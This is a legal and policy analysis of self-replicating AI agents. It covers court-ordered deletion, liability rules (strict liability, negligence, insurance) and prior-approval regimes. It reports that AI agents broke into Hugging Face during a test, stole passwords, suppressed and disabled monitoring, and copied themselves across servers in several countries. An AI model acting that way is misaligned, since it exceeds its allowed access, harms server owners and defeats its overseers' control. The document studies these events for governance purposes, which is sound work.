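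The FBI tested the deletion command and found that it didn't disturb a computer's normal functions or collect its contents. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it used nine warrants to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The French-led operation also needed a legal framework abroad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that operations in ten countries sent 59,475 disinfection payloads.

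The FBI and Welchia's creator both entered strangers' computers without the owners' permission and deleted a malicious program. The FBI's conduct was lawful because a judge had approved it and the CFAA has an exception for authorised law enforcement. The FBI also used a tested command that couldn't spread by itself, which is probably why its operation didn't cause the disruption that Welchia did.

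### Privacy and damage

Owners have reason to dislike this power even when officials use it carefully. The police enter a home or office computer, and the owner may not find out for months. The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* reported that the court in the PlugX case let officials delay public disclosure until January. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers. The judge usually hears only from the government. When a 2016 change to the federal rules allowed one warrant to cover damaged computers across the country, Senator Ron Wyden and others objected that a single judge could authorise the hacking of thousands of innocent people.

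The FBI's defenders can answer that these people had already been hacked, and that leaving a criminal's program in place hardly protects their privacy. This argument is persuasive for a command that only deletes one file, but it would be much less persuasive if officials had to search through a computer.

The other objection is that a cleanup could cause damage. During the Coreflood operation, Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that nobody can be sure what a command will do on other people's machines. A program that is harmless on an office computer might interrupt a hospital scanner. Sekoia faced a similar problem with PlugX. Cleaning the infected USB drives as well as the computers carried some risk to people's files, but if officials left the drives alone, the worm could come back. The Justice Department has reported no damage from its operation,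 but a few successes with simple programs don't show that the risk is always small.

### Could a court order the deletion of an AI copy?

A judge could probably issue such a warrant for an AI agent that had copied itself onto hacked servers, because the agent's parameters and tools are files on a computer, like PlugX. The Council of Europe's report confirms that the Budapest Convention does not affect lawful government action of this kind.

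The 2016 rule allows one warrant for computers in many districts when officials are investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the same three damage offences that require a person's intent. If it became clear that an agent had spread without anyone meaning it to, there might be no such violation to investigate. This would seldom stop officials in the first few days, when they could not yet rule out a human culprit. But they could later lose the power to delete the agent by proving that no one had meant it to spread, which would be a strange result. Congress could fix this by basing the power on the damage to the computers instead of a suspected crime.

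The practical difficulties are greater. In all three operations, officials used the criminals' means of control, but a copied agent may have no delete command and no server to take over. Officials would then have to find another way in or get the owner's help. An agent might also detect the attempt and move, which PlugX could not do. The PlugX warrants ran for about five months, while an agent in the Palisade demonstration got from Canada to India, through two other countries, in under three hours. Deletion could still help if it removed copies faster than they multiplied, but courts and police would have to work much faster and in several countries at once.

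AI copies are easier to deal with in one respect because of their size. Capable models need expensive chips, and a fairly small number of cloud companies own many of them, so officials could order a company to shut down a machine without accessing it themselves. They would still need to identify the right machine, which may be difficult because thousands of customers may be legally running the same open-weight model with identical files. Before deleting an agent, they would need to save a record, since deletion may destroy the best evidence of what it did. They would also have to remove the notes and stolen passwords that later agents could use.

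An agent might also rent a server with money it had earned or been given. It would not have broken into anything, and the server would not be a damaged computer, so the 2016 rule on such computers would not apply. The cloud company could close the account under its terms of service, but it would first have to find out that its customer was a program.

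## Who pays when nobody meant the harm?

Victims usually bear their own losses unless they can prove that somebody was careless. The law makes exceptions for some dangerous things, such as tigers, explosives and nuclear reactors, whose keepers must pay for the damage even if they took reasonable care. No court is known to have added AI to that list. Existing law could probably make a careless AI developer pay for moderate damage, but no liability rule works well once the damage exceeds the developer's assets.

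### Dangerous things that escape

In December 1860 water from a new reservoir in Lancashire burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner, John Rylands, had left the work to contractors and didn't know about the shafts. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay anyway. A lower-court judge in the case had written that a person who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

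English courts have since narrowed the rule to extraordinary uses of land that create an exceptional danger, and it doesn't cover personal injury. In a 1965 case about foot-and-mouth disease, the self-replicating virus had allegedly escaped from a research institute in Surrey, and officials closed the local cattle markets. The judge thought the institute could owe compensation to farmers whose cattle were at risk, but not to the auctioneers who had sued, because they had lost only business. Like the auctioneers, many victims of an escaped AI agent would lose only business.

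The keeper of a wild animal is also strictly liable for the harm it does, even if the cage was good. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for the same rule for AI, using the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. American law makes an exception for native species. If a captured fox escapes and goes back to living wild in its home area, its former keeper is no longer strictly liable for what it does. An escaped copy of an open-weight model could similarly be hard to tell apart from the legal copies.

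### The American test, factor by factor

American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Many still identify these activities using the six factors in the 1977 edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of court decisions. The table applies the factors to a company that tests hacking agents with some safeguards switched off.

| Factor | Blasting in a city | Testing hacking agents |
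|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or goods | Yes | High risk of intrusion, but physical harm is less likely |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes | Moderate so far, possibly much greater |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Yes | Disputed |
| The activity is uncommon | Yes | Yes for now |
| The place is unsuitable | Yes | Arguably, if agents can reach the internet |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Often not | Disputed, since tests also reveal dangers |

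Courts weigh the factors together, and a plaintiff doesn't need all six. The newer Restatement has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that developing the most advanced AI could conceivably qualify, but that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of activities that do.

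Under the third factor, any evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings would weaken a strict liability claim over the July 2026 intrusion, because it would suggest that more care could have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a leak of a toxic, flammable chemical from a railway tank car near Chicago. It reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so ordinary negligence law was enough.

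### One payer for a nuclear accident

Two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, set the pattern for nuclear liability. The operator of the plant must pay for an accident without anyone having to prove fault. The treaties also make the operator alone liable, so victims can't sue the company that made a faulty valve. In return, a country may cap what the operator owes, but the operator must carry insurance or other financial security for that amount. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims.

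Channelling all liability to the nuclear operator saves victims from having to work out which supplier was to blame, and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy. But it also gives suppliers less reason to be careful. The caps on operators' liability were originally very low. The Vienna Convention let countries set them as low as $5 million in 1963 money. Under the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, operators must be liable for at least €700 million.

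The United States has its own system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. Each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. Because owners may have to pay for an accident at another company's plant, they have a good reason to care how other companies run their plants.

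The American scheme has never faced a very large accident. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island. Japan puts no cap on an operator's liability but required only 120 billion yen of cover for a site like Fukushima Daiichi. Compensation for the accident there has passed 10 trillion yen, so the required cover was little more than 1% of the total. TEPCO, the operator, couldn't pay the rest alone, so the Japanese government kept it solvent to let it continue paying.

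### A duty to repair the damage

The Parties to the Cartagena Protocol adopted a separate treaty on liability, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress, in 2010. It took effect in March 2018 and has more than fifty Parties. It mainly requires action, supervised by a government authority, when a living modified organism damages biodiversity. The damage must be significant, and either measurable or otherwise observable, and the organism must have come from a cross-border movement, whether intentional or not.

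The duty falls on the "operator", meaning anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism. National law decides whether that is the developer, the permit holder, the importer or somebody else. The operator must tell the authority immediately, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to contain and repair it. If the original condition can't be restored, the operator may have to replace what was lost, possibly at another site. The authority can do the work itself and charge the operator. If damage is sufficiently likely without a prompt response, the operator must act before it occurs.

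The treaty doesn't make these duties depend on fault, although countries may allow exceptions for war and acts of God and may cap the cost. Its financial provisions are weaker, since it lets countries require insurance but doesn't oblige them to, and it leaves a farmer's lost income to each country's ordinary law. The operator of a self-sustaining gene drive might have no way to restore anything.

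A response duty of this kind would suit AI quite well. After the July intrusion, OpenAI would have had to help find the stolen passwords and the notes its agents had left behind, and pay for the two weeks of repairs that Hugging Face's staff had to do. The preventive part of the duty might already have applied on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the test. But the duty only works if the authority can find the operator. If an unknown person launches a self-copying agent built on an open-weight model, the authority can clean up but can't bill anyone for the work.

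### Rice that nobody had approved

Ordinary negligence law has dealt with one large-scale escape of a self-spreading technology. LLRICE 601 was a rice modified to survive a weedkiller. The company that developed it, which Bayer later bought, field-tested it in the United States between 1998 and 2001 but never sold it. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces had turned up in the commercial long-grain crop. Officials saw no danger to health, but Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and prices fell sharply.

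Government investigators never established how the rice got out. In early court filings, Bayer blamed the farmers and an "act of God". Farmers argued that the company and its partners had handled the field trials carelessly. The first federal jury, in December 2009, awarded two Missouri farmers about $2 million. An Arkansas jury then awarded a group of farmers about $6 million in compensation and $42 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 farmers, an average of up to about $68,000 each.

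The farmers had an advantage over the auctioneers in Surrey. Negligence law doesn't usually compensate people who lose only money, but the federal judge treated the mixing of modified rice into the farmers' crops as damage to their property. A company whose servers an AI agent has taken over could try the same argument, though it is less certain to work because a technician can usually restore a server.

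The case gives some support to using negligence law for harm that nobody intended. Bayer paid even though it hadn't meant to contaminate anything and the rice had never been on sale. But Bayer could afford to pay, and a genetic test linked the contamination to one product. Even so, the settlement came almost five years after the announcement, a very long time in AI development.

### California's suit against OpenAI

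The California Attorney General's complaint of 16 November 2026 relies on two bodies of state law, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as a factory filling a town with fumes. Unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

The complaint alleges four kinds of failure:

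- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without adequate safeguards or oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.
- It broke its own internal policies while assuring customers and the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored.
- It obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

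The lawsuit also draws on OpenAI's later disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is asking the court to end the alleged nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices and impose civil penalties. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices. The complaint's title doesn't include damages for Hugging Face.

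OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer wasn't due before mid-December.

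The nuisance claim is ambitious but has a precedent in California. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was harmful. They later settled for $305 million. The paint was still on the walls, but the July attack was over, so California has to show a continuing danger. That is probably why the complaint emphasizes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Courts elsewhere have been wary of such claims, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioid painkillers.

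The deception claim may be easier to prove because the court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what it did, without deciding how a careful AI developer behaves. The drawback is that this claim would have been weaker against a company that promised nothing.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, because the maximum is $2,500 per violation and the judge would decide what counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions counted, the maximum would be about $44 million. If each misled customer counted, it could be many billions of dollars. The order to change practices therefore probably matters more than the fines.

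### When the AI did it by itself

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

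This law deals directly with harm that nobody intended, because it bars the defence that "the agent did it", the AI equivalent of Bayer's act of God. But a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, and a developer may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers a person who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. Barring OpenAI from blaming the agents doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. A negligence claim doesn't require that knowledge.

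LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through agents. It isn't asking for damages. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. LASST's founder said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, wasn't taking action. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

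Other plaintiffs, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups, sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Florida's attorney general had earlier asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

### The case for strict liability

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that the law should treat advanced AI like dynamite and nuclear waste. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful everyone is, and that the companies creating that risk should pay for the harm. Strict liability would also spare judges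 and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means.

Porcaro suggests making the hosting provider and the user of a model jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. This would help victims when the user has no money, and it differs from nuclear channelling, which makes only one party liable. But if an agent has copied itself onto a hacked server, the server's owner is a victim too, so the rule would have to exclude unwilling hosts. Porcaro also admits that courts developed the doctrine for physical harm and may not extend it to stolen data. State legislatures could extend it by statute.

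Under negligence law, a company's liability depends mostly on whether it took sensible precautions. A company that took every precaution known to science may owe nothing, even if the remaining danger was large. Strict liability makes the company count that danger as a cost when deciding whether to do something dangerous at all. In a July 2026 paper, Weil argued that this matters for AI because some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent.

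### The case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) argues that a court can find it negligent to release something that can't be released safely. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that told a jury nobody could have made its model safe would invite the question of why it released the model.

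Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the costs of a useful feature but receive only part of its benefits. Suppose a medical chatbot's advice on drug doses is worth $100 million a year to the public, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and remove the feature, even though the public is $80 million better off with it. Supporters of strict liability, including Weil, would use subsidies to correct this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about that feature, and that nobody could administer a separate subsidy for each feature.

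This objection is convincing for chatbots but much less so for the July intrusion, because nobody outside OpenAI benefited when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Safety tests do have wider benefits, and strict liability could discourage them. But a company can usually reduce its risk of liability by isolating the test better, which is what the rule is meant to encourage.

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues for different rules for different uses and harms. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects strict liability across the board. Another candidate is product liability, which *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) would base on whether a safety guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers expect. That could work for a released chatbot, but it would probably not cover the July agents, because OpenAI was testing them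 internally and had not sold them.

Negligence law has gaps too. Victims may struggle to show what a secretive company did wrong, and they often can't recover purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan suggests two changes that courts could make on their own. First, developers would owe a duty to guard against acts by agents that would be crimes if a person committed them, even if the only loss is financial. Second, if a model clearly malfunctions, a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, or the developer might even have to prove that it was careful. The second change would make little difference in the July case, because so much evidence is already public. It would help far more where the developer holds the only records, or where agents have tampered with them.

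With these changes, negligence would be nearly the same as strict liability when an agent breaks into someone's computer. For that narrow group of cases, it would be simpler to pass a statute making whoever runs the agent pay for the harm, even without fault. Such a statute probably wouldn't discourage any useful activity.

### When the loss is larger than the company

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If a precaution costing $2 billion would remove the risk, society would gain $8 billion overall, but a developer that cares only about money would decline because it would be spending $2 billion to save $1 billion.

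Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better, because a careful company can escape liability altogether and so has a reason to be careful. The article gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show each programme's cost plus the expected loss under strict liability.

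| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the company | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. If a negligence court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would upgrade, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing after an accident, compared with $60 million under the basic programme. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company would stay with the basic one. A negligence rule therefore helps here only if the court requires less care than would be best for society.

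In general, let p be the risk of an accident without a precaution, r the risk that remains with it, and A the company's assets, and suppose any accident would cost more than A. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth up to (p − r) × A to the company. Under negligence, it is worth up to p × A, provided the court accepts the precaution as sufficient care. Negligence therefore gives the company a stronger incentive to take the precaution whenever some risk remains. If the precaution removes the risk completely, r is zero and the incentives are the same, as they are for the $2 billion precaution.

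Leading AI developers are now worth well over $100 billion, which raises the limit on what they could pay in damages. But much of that value rests on investors' hopes for future profits and could vanish after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore recommend adding safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums that depend on safety. An insurer would then charge for the risk in advance, while the company can still pay.

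For the developer worth $100 billion, a fair premium would be 1% of the amount insured, and the precaution would cut it to zero. The precaution would therefore save the developer money only if the law required more than $200 billion of cover, about twelve times what the whole American nuclear scheme could raise. Weil and colleagues themselves say that losses in the hundreds of billions may test the limits of what anyone can insure. One faulty model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which insurers dislike. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

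The insurer must also be able to tell whether the company took the precaution. A fire insurer can inspect the sprinklers and has centuries of data on fires. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents that escape, so a premium might be little more than a guess. If the premium doesn't fall when the company becomes safer, the insurance compensates victims but gives the company no reason to take care.

AI developers could instead copy the American nuclear scheme, with each promising to help compensate the victims of any member's accident. If ten developers promised $10 billion each, victims could claim up to $100 billion in total, and each developer would want to know how safe its rivals were because it might have to pay for their accidents. However, developers might not want to share their secrets with rivals, and such sharing might also raise objections from competition authorities.

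Compulsory insurance of a few hundred million dollars would comfortably cover smaller losses, such as those from an intrusion like July's, and would keep a small firm running dangerous agents from leaving its victims with nothing. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes another way to compensate people quickly, a no-fault scheme that pays victims without first deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme deters carelessness only if riskier companies pay more into it.

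### Charging for near misses

Weil's more radical answer to uninsurable disasters is to let people sue over events that were "nearly catastrophic" (AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024)). Courts would add punitive damages to the award for a small accident if the same conduct could have caused a huge one. The company would then pay for the risk of the huge accident while the company still existed and had money.

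The developer worth $100 billion faces only $1 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. Suppose its conduct also has a 20% chance of causing a $10 million accident that reveals the danger. To make the developer bear the other $9 billion of expected loss, a court would have to award $45 billion after the small accident ($9 billion divided by 0.2). The developer could pay that, and the prospect of paying it would make the $2 billion precaution well worth taking.

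But that award is 4,500 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which here would usually limit the award to about $90 million. Punitive damages also normally require recklessness or worse, so a legislature would have to create a new kind of award and persuade the courts to accept it. A jury would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand.

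The method also depends on small accidents being fairly common. If the warning accident were less than 9% likely, the necessary award would exceed $100 billion and bankrupt the developer. A company that expected to pay $45 billion for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide one.

A weaker version still seems worthwhile. A court could consider what an agent was able to do as well as what it happened to break, and increase the award within the existing limits. The award for the July intrusion would then exceed the repair bill, though it would cover only a tiny part of a trillion-dollar risk.

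### Harm after which no court sits

Liability deters a company by threatening it with a later judgment. If an AI system killed everyone, or destroyed the institutions that enforce judgments, nobody could sue or collect. The company's expected payment for that outcome is therefore zero under strict liability, negligence or any other liability rule, and raising the cap on damages or forbidding bankruptcy wouldn't change it. Insurance doesn't help either, because an insurer that would never have to pay has no reason to charge for the risk.

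Executives would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution. But they may think the danger is much smaller than other people do, or believe that a less careful rival will go ahead if they stop. Liability can affect such a risk only through earlier events, such as near misses and smaller accidents with the same cause. If there might be no warning accident, the government has to act before the company runs the risk.

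## Could autonomous AI be made subject to prior approval and containment rules?

Yes, and parts of such a system already exist. The European Union regulates the most capable AI models based on their capabilities, regardless of anyone's intent, and developers must justify a release beforehand. But neither the EU nor the United States formally requires official approval before release. Existing rules are also weak on developers' internal tests, where the July 2026 intrusion began, and on models that anyone can download.

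### Regulating what a system can do

The Cartagena Protocol applies to an organism because it can replicate genetic material, without requiring proof that anyone meant harm. The nearest AI equivalent is the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

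A Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, every developer that signs must assess four risks, including loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists self-replication and misalignment with human intent among the possible sources of risk, so a European regulator can ask about misalignment without looking for a wrongdoer.

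The 10²⁵ threshold is a poor guide to whether a model can replicate, though. It is based on how developers made the model, and critics object to the Protocol's definition of a modified organism for the same reason. A common estimate of the operations used to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from Canada to India in Palisade's demonstration, has about 27 billion parameters. If the Chinese company Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the earlier Qwen3 models, training took 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴, operations, a little over half the threshold.

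The Commission can add a model to the group because of its capabilities, but only after someone notices them. The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to 5–15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Directly testing whether a system can replicate would be more accurate than counting operations, but would cost more.

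### A definition and four test cases

A law aimed at replication would need a definition. One possible wording is:

> An AI system is self-propagating if, without human help, it can set up a running copy of itself, or of another AI system that continues its activity, on a computer where either the person responsible for the system or the computer's owner has not approved the copy.

The table applies it to four cases.

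| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program that copies files | No | It isn't an AI system |
| An open-weight model that users copy | Not as a file | People make each copy, but an agent that someone builds from the file may be covered |
| An agent that starts sub-agents on request | Only if it could also start them elsewhere | The operator and the computer's owner have approved the sub-agents |
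| An agent that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself | Yes | It has shown that it can |

The wording includes "another AI system" because the Claude agents in Palisade's tests installed a copy of Qwen rather than Claude. It requires approval from both the person responsible for the agent and the server's owner because either approval alone would not cover every case. A criminal who launches a hacking agent approves of its copies, but the owners of the hacked servers don't. If an agent rents a server with money it has earned, the server's owner has agreed to the rental, but the person responsible for the agent may not know about it.

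The sub-agent case is the hardest, because an agent that starts sub-agents when asked may also be able to break into a server. A definition based on ability would probably cover most leading agents, since Claude Opus 4.6 usually set up a working copy in Palisade's tests. That is acceptable if the definition only decides which systems need an assessment. The Protocol also covers much harmless maize and leaves risk assessors to identify the dangerous cases. A criminal ban would need to be narrower and apply to people who let a system make unapproved copies.

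Regulators would have to choose a standard test, specifying how well defended the target is and what success rate counts. They should ignore the barriers around a system when deciding whether the definition covers it. A modified mosquito in a cage is still a modified organism, and the cage only affects which procedure applies. The definition would then probably have covered the July agents, even though they copied no models, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 could already replicate in Palisade's tests.

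### Who can stop a release?

Under the EU Code, a developer must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before putting a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In most cases, the developer must also have outside evaluators test the model.

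This puts the burden of argument on the developer, as a burden-of-proof rule should, but the developer also decides whether its own argument is good enough. It can put the model on sale without waiting for the AI Office to reply, whereas under the Protocol's procedure the organism normally stays out if the ministry doesn't reply to the exporter.

The AI Office has enforcement powers once a model is released. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Enforcement began on 2 August, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can evaluate a model, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and following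 it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

The Code also has a shortcut that resembles the Protocol's comparison between a modified organism and its unmodified parent. A developer can skip outside testing if a new model scores no higher than one that has already been through the process and no known difference between them would materially increase the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but a model's aims could change while its scores stay the same. OpenAI had trained one of the July models to be persistent, for example, and a developer would have to recognise that such a change matters.

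In the United States, Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that officials identify these models through classified benchmarking and that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. An October analysis in Lawfare called it a de facto licensing system, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers may not know what they have to prove, and the public can't tell what officials checked. A mandatory process with published criteria would be easier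 to defend than a voluntary one that companies are afraid to refuse.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go a little further. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the measures that address loss of control. The bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in government testing, though it doesn't say they must pass. It would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

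Opponents of licensing warn that developers would move to countries that don't require it. That is less of a problem for a rule like the EU's, which applies to any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. A more serious weakness is that all these checks focus mainly on releases. Officials had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July intrusion during an internal test.

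### From fixed safety levels to safety arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, a form of graded containment loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the levels only to describe the protections on existing models. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", so it now asks what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. It has four thresholds:

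- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- automated research in key fields, including AI itself

Anthropic no longer has a threshold for AI replication. In 2024 it concluded that the ability to replicate, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for the next set of safeguards.

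An air filter that stops one bacterium will stop most others, but a barrier that holds one AI model may fail against the next, which may find a flaw in it. This is a good reason to prefer arguments to lists of controls. However, arguments are harder to inspect, because somebody has to judge them rather than check off a list. Anthropic currently judges its own arguments. Outside reviewers of some of its risk reports can criticise its decisions but not block them. Anthropic accepts that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

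Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The policy then requires it to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and publish risk reports. It has to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument for safety.

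Critics of self-regulation would blame this on companies writing their own rules. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the problem to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only AI meeting at Asilomar, which produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar approach lets the people who profit from a technology decide which of its risks are discussed, while the public and regulators can only react. Scientists who returned to the subject in 2000 concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts.

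The criticism applies even more strongly to AI. Many of the biologists at Asilomar depended on government grants, which gave the US government a way to enforce the 1976 rules, but the leading AI companies don't need such grants. GovAI describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so the developers' choice of which dangers to rank has also influenced legislation. When a company breaks its own rules, it also judges how much that matters. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some evaluations three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It found that the risk was minimal (Anthropic (2026)).

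None of this shows that the rules themselves are bad. Asilomar improved laboratory safety, and Anthropic disclosed its lapses when it could have kept quiet. Developers also know things about their models that regulators need to learn. The EU Code is a reasonable compromise because independent experts wrote it with comments from developers and civil society.

### Red lines, registers and consent

No existing AI rule gives a state the right to refuse an autonomous system that might reach its computers uninvited. The EU controls which models companies may sell in Europe, much as a country consents to an import. A rule about sales would not cover an agent that escapes from a test in California and installs itself on a computer in Nairobi, because nobody sold it there.

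An international ban could partly replace consent, because states would agree once on what nobody may do. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away. Their examples included a ban on systems that can replicate without human authorisation.

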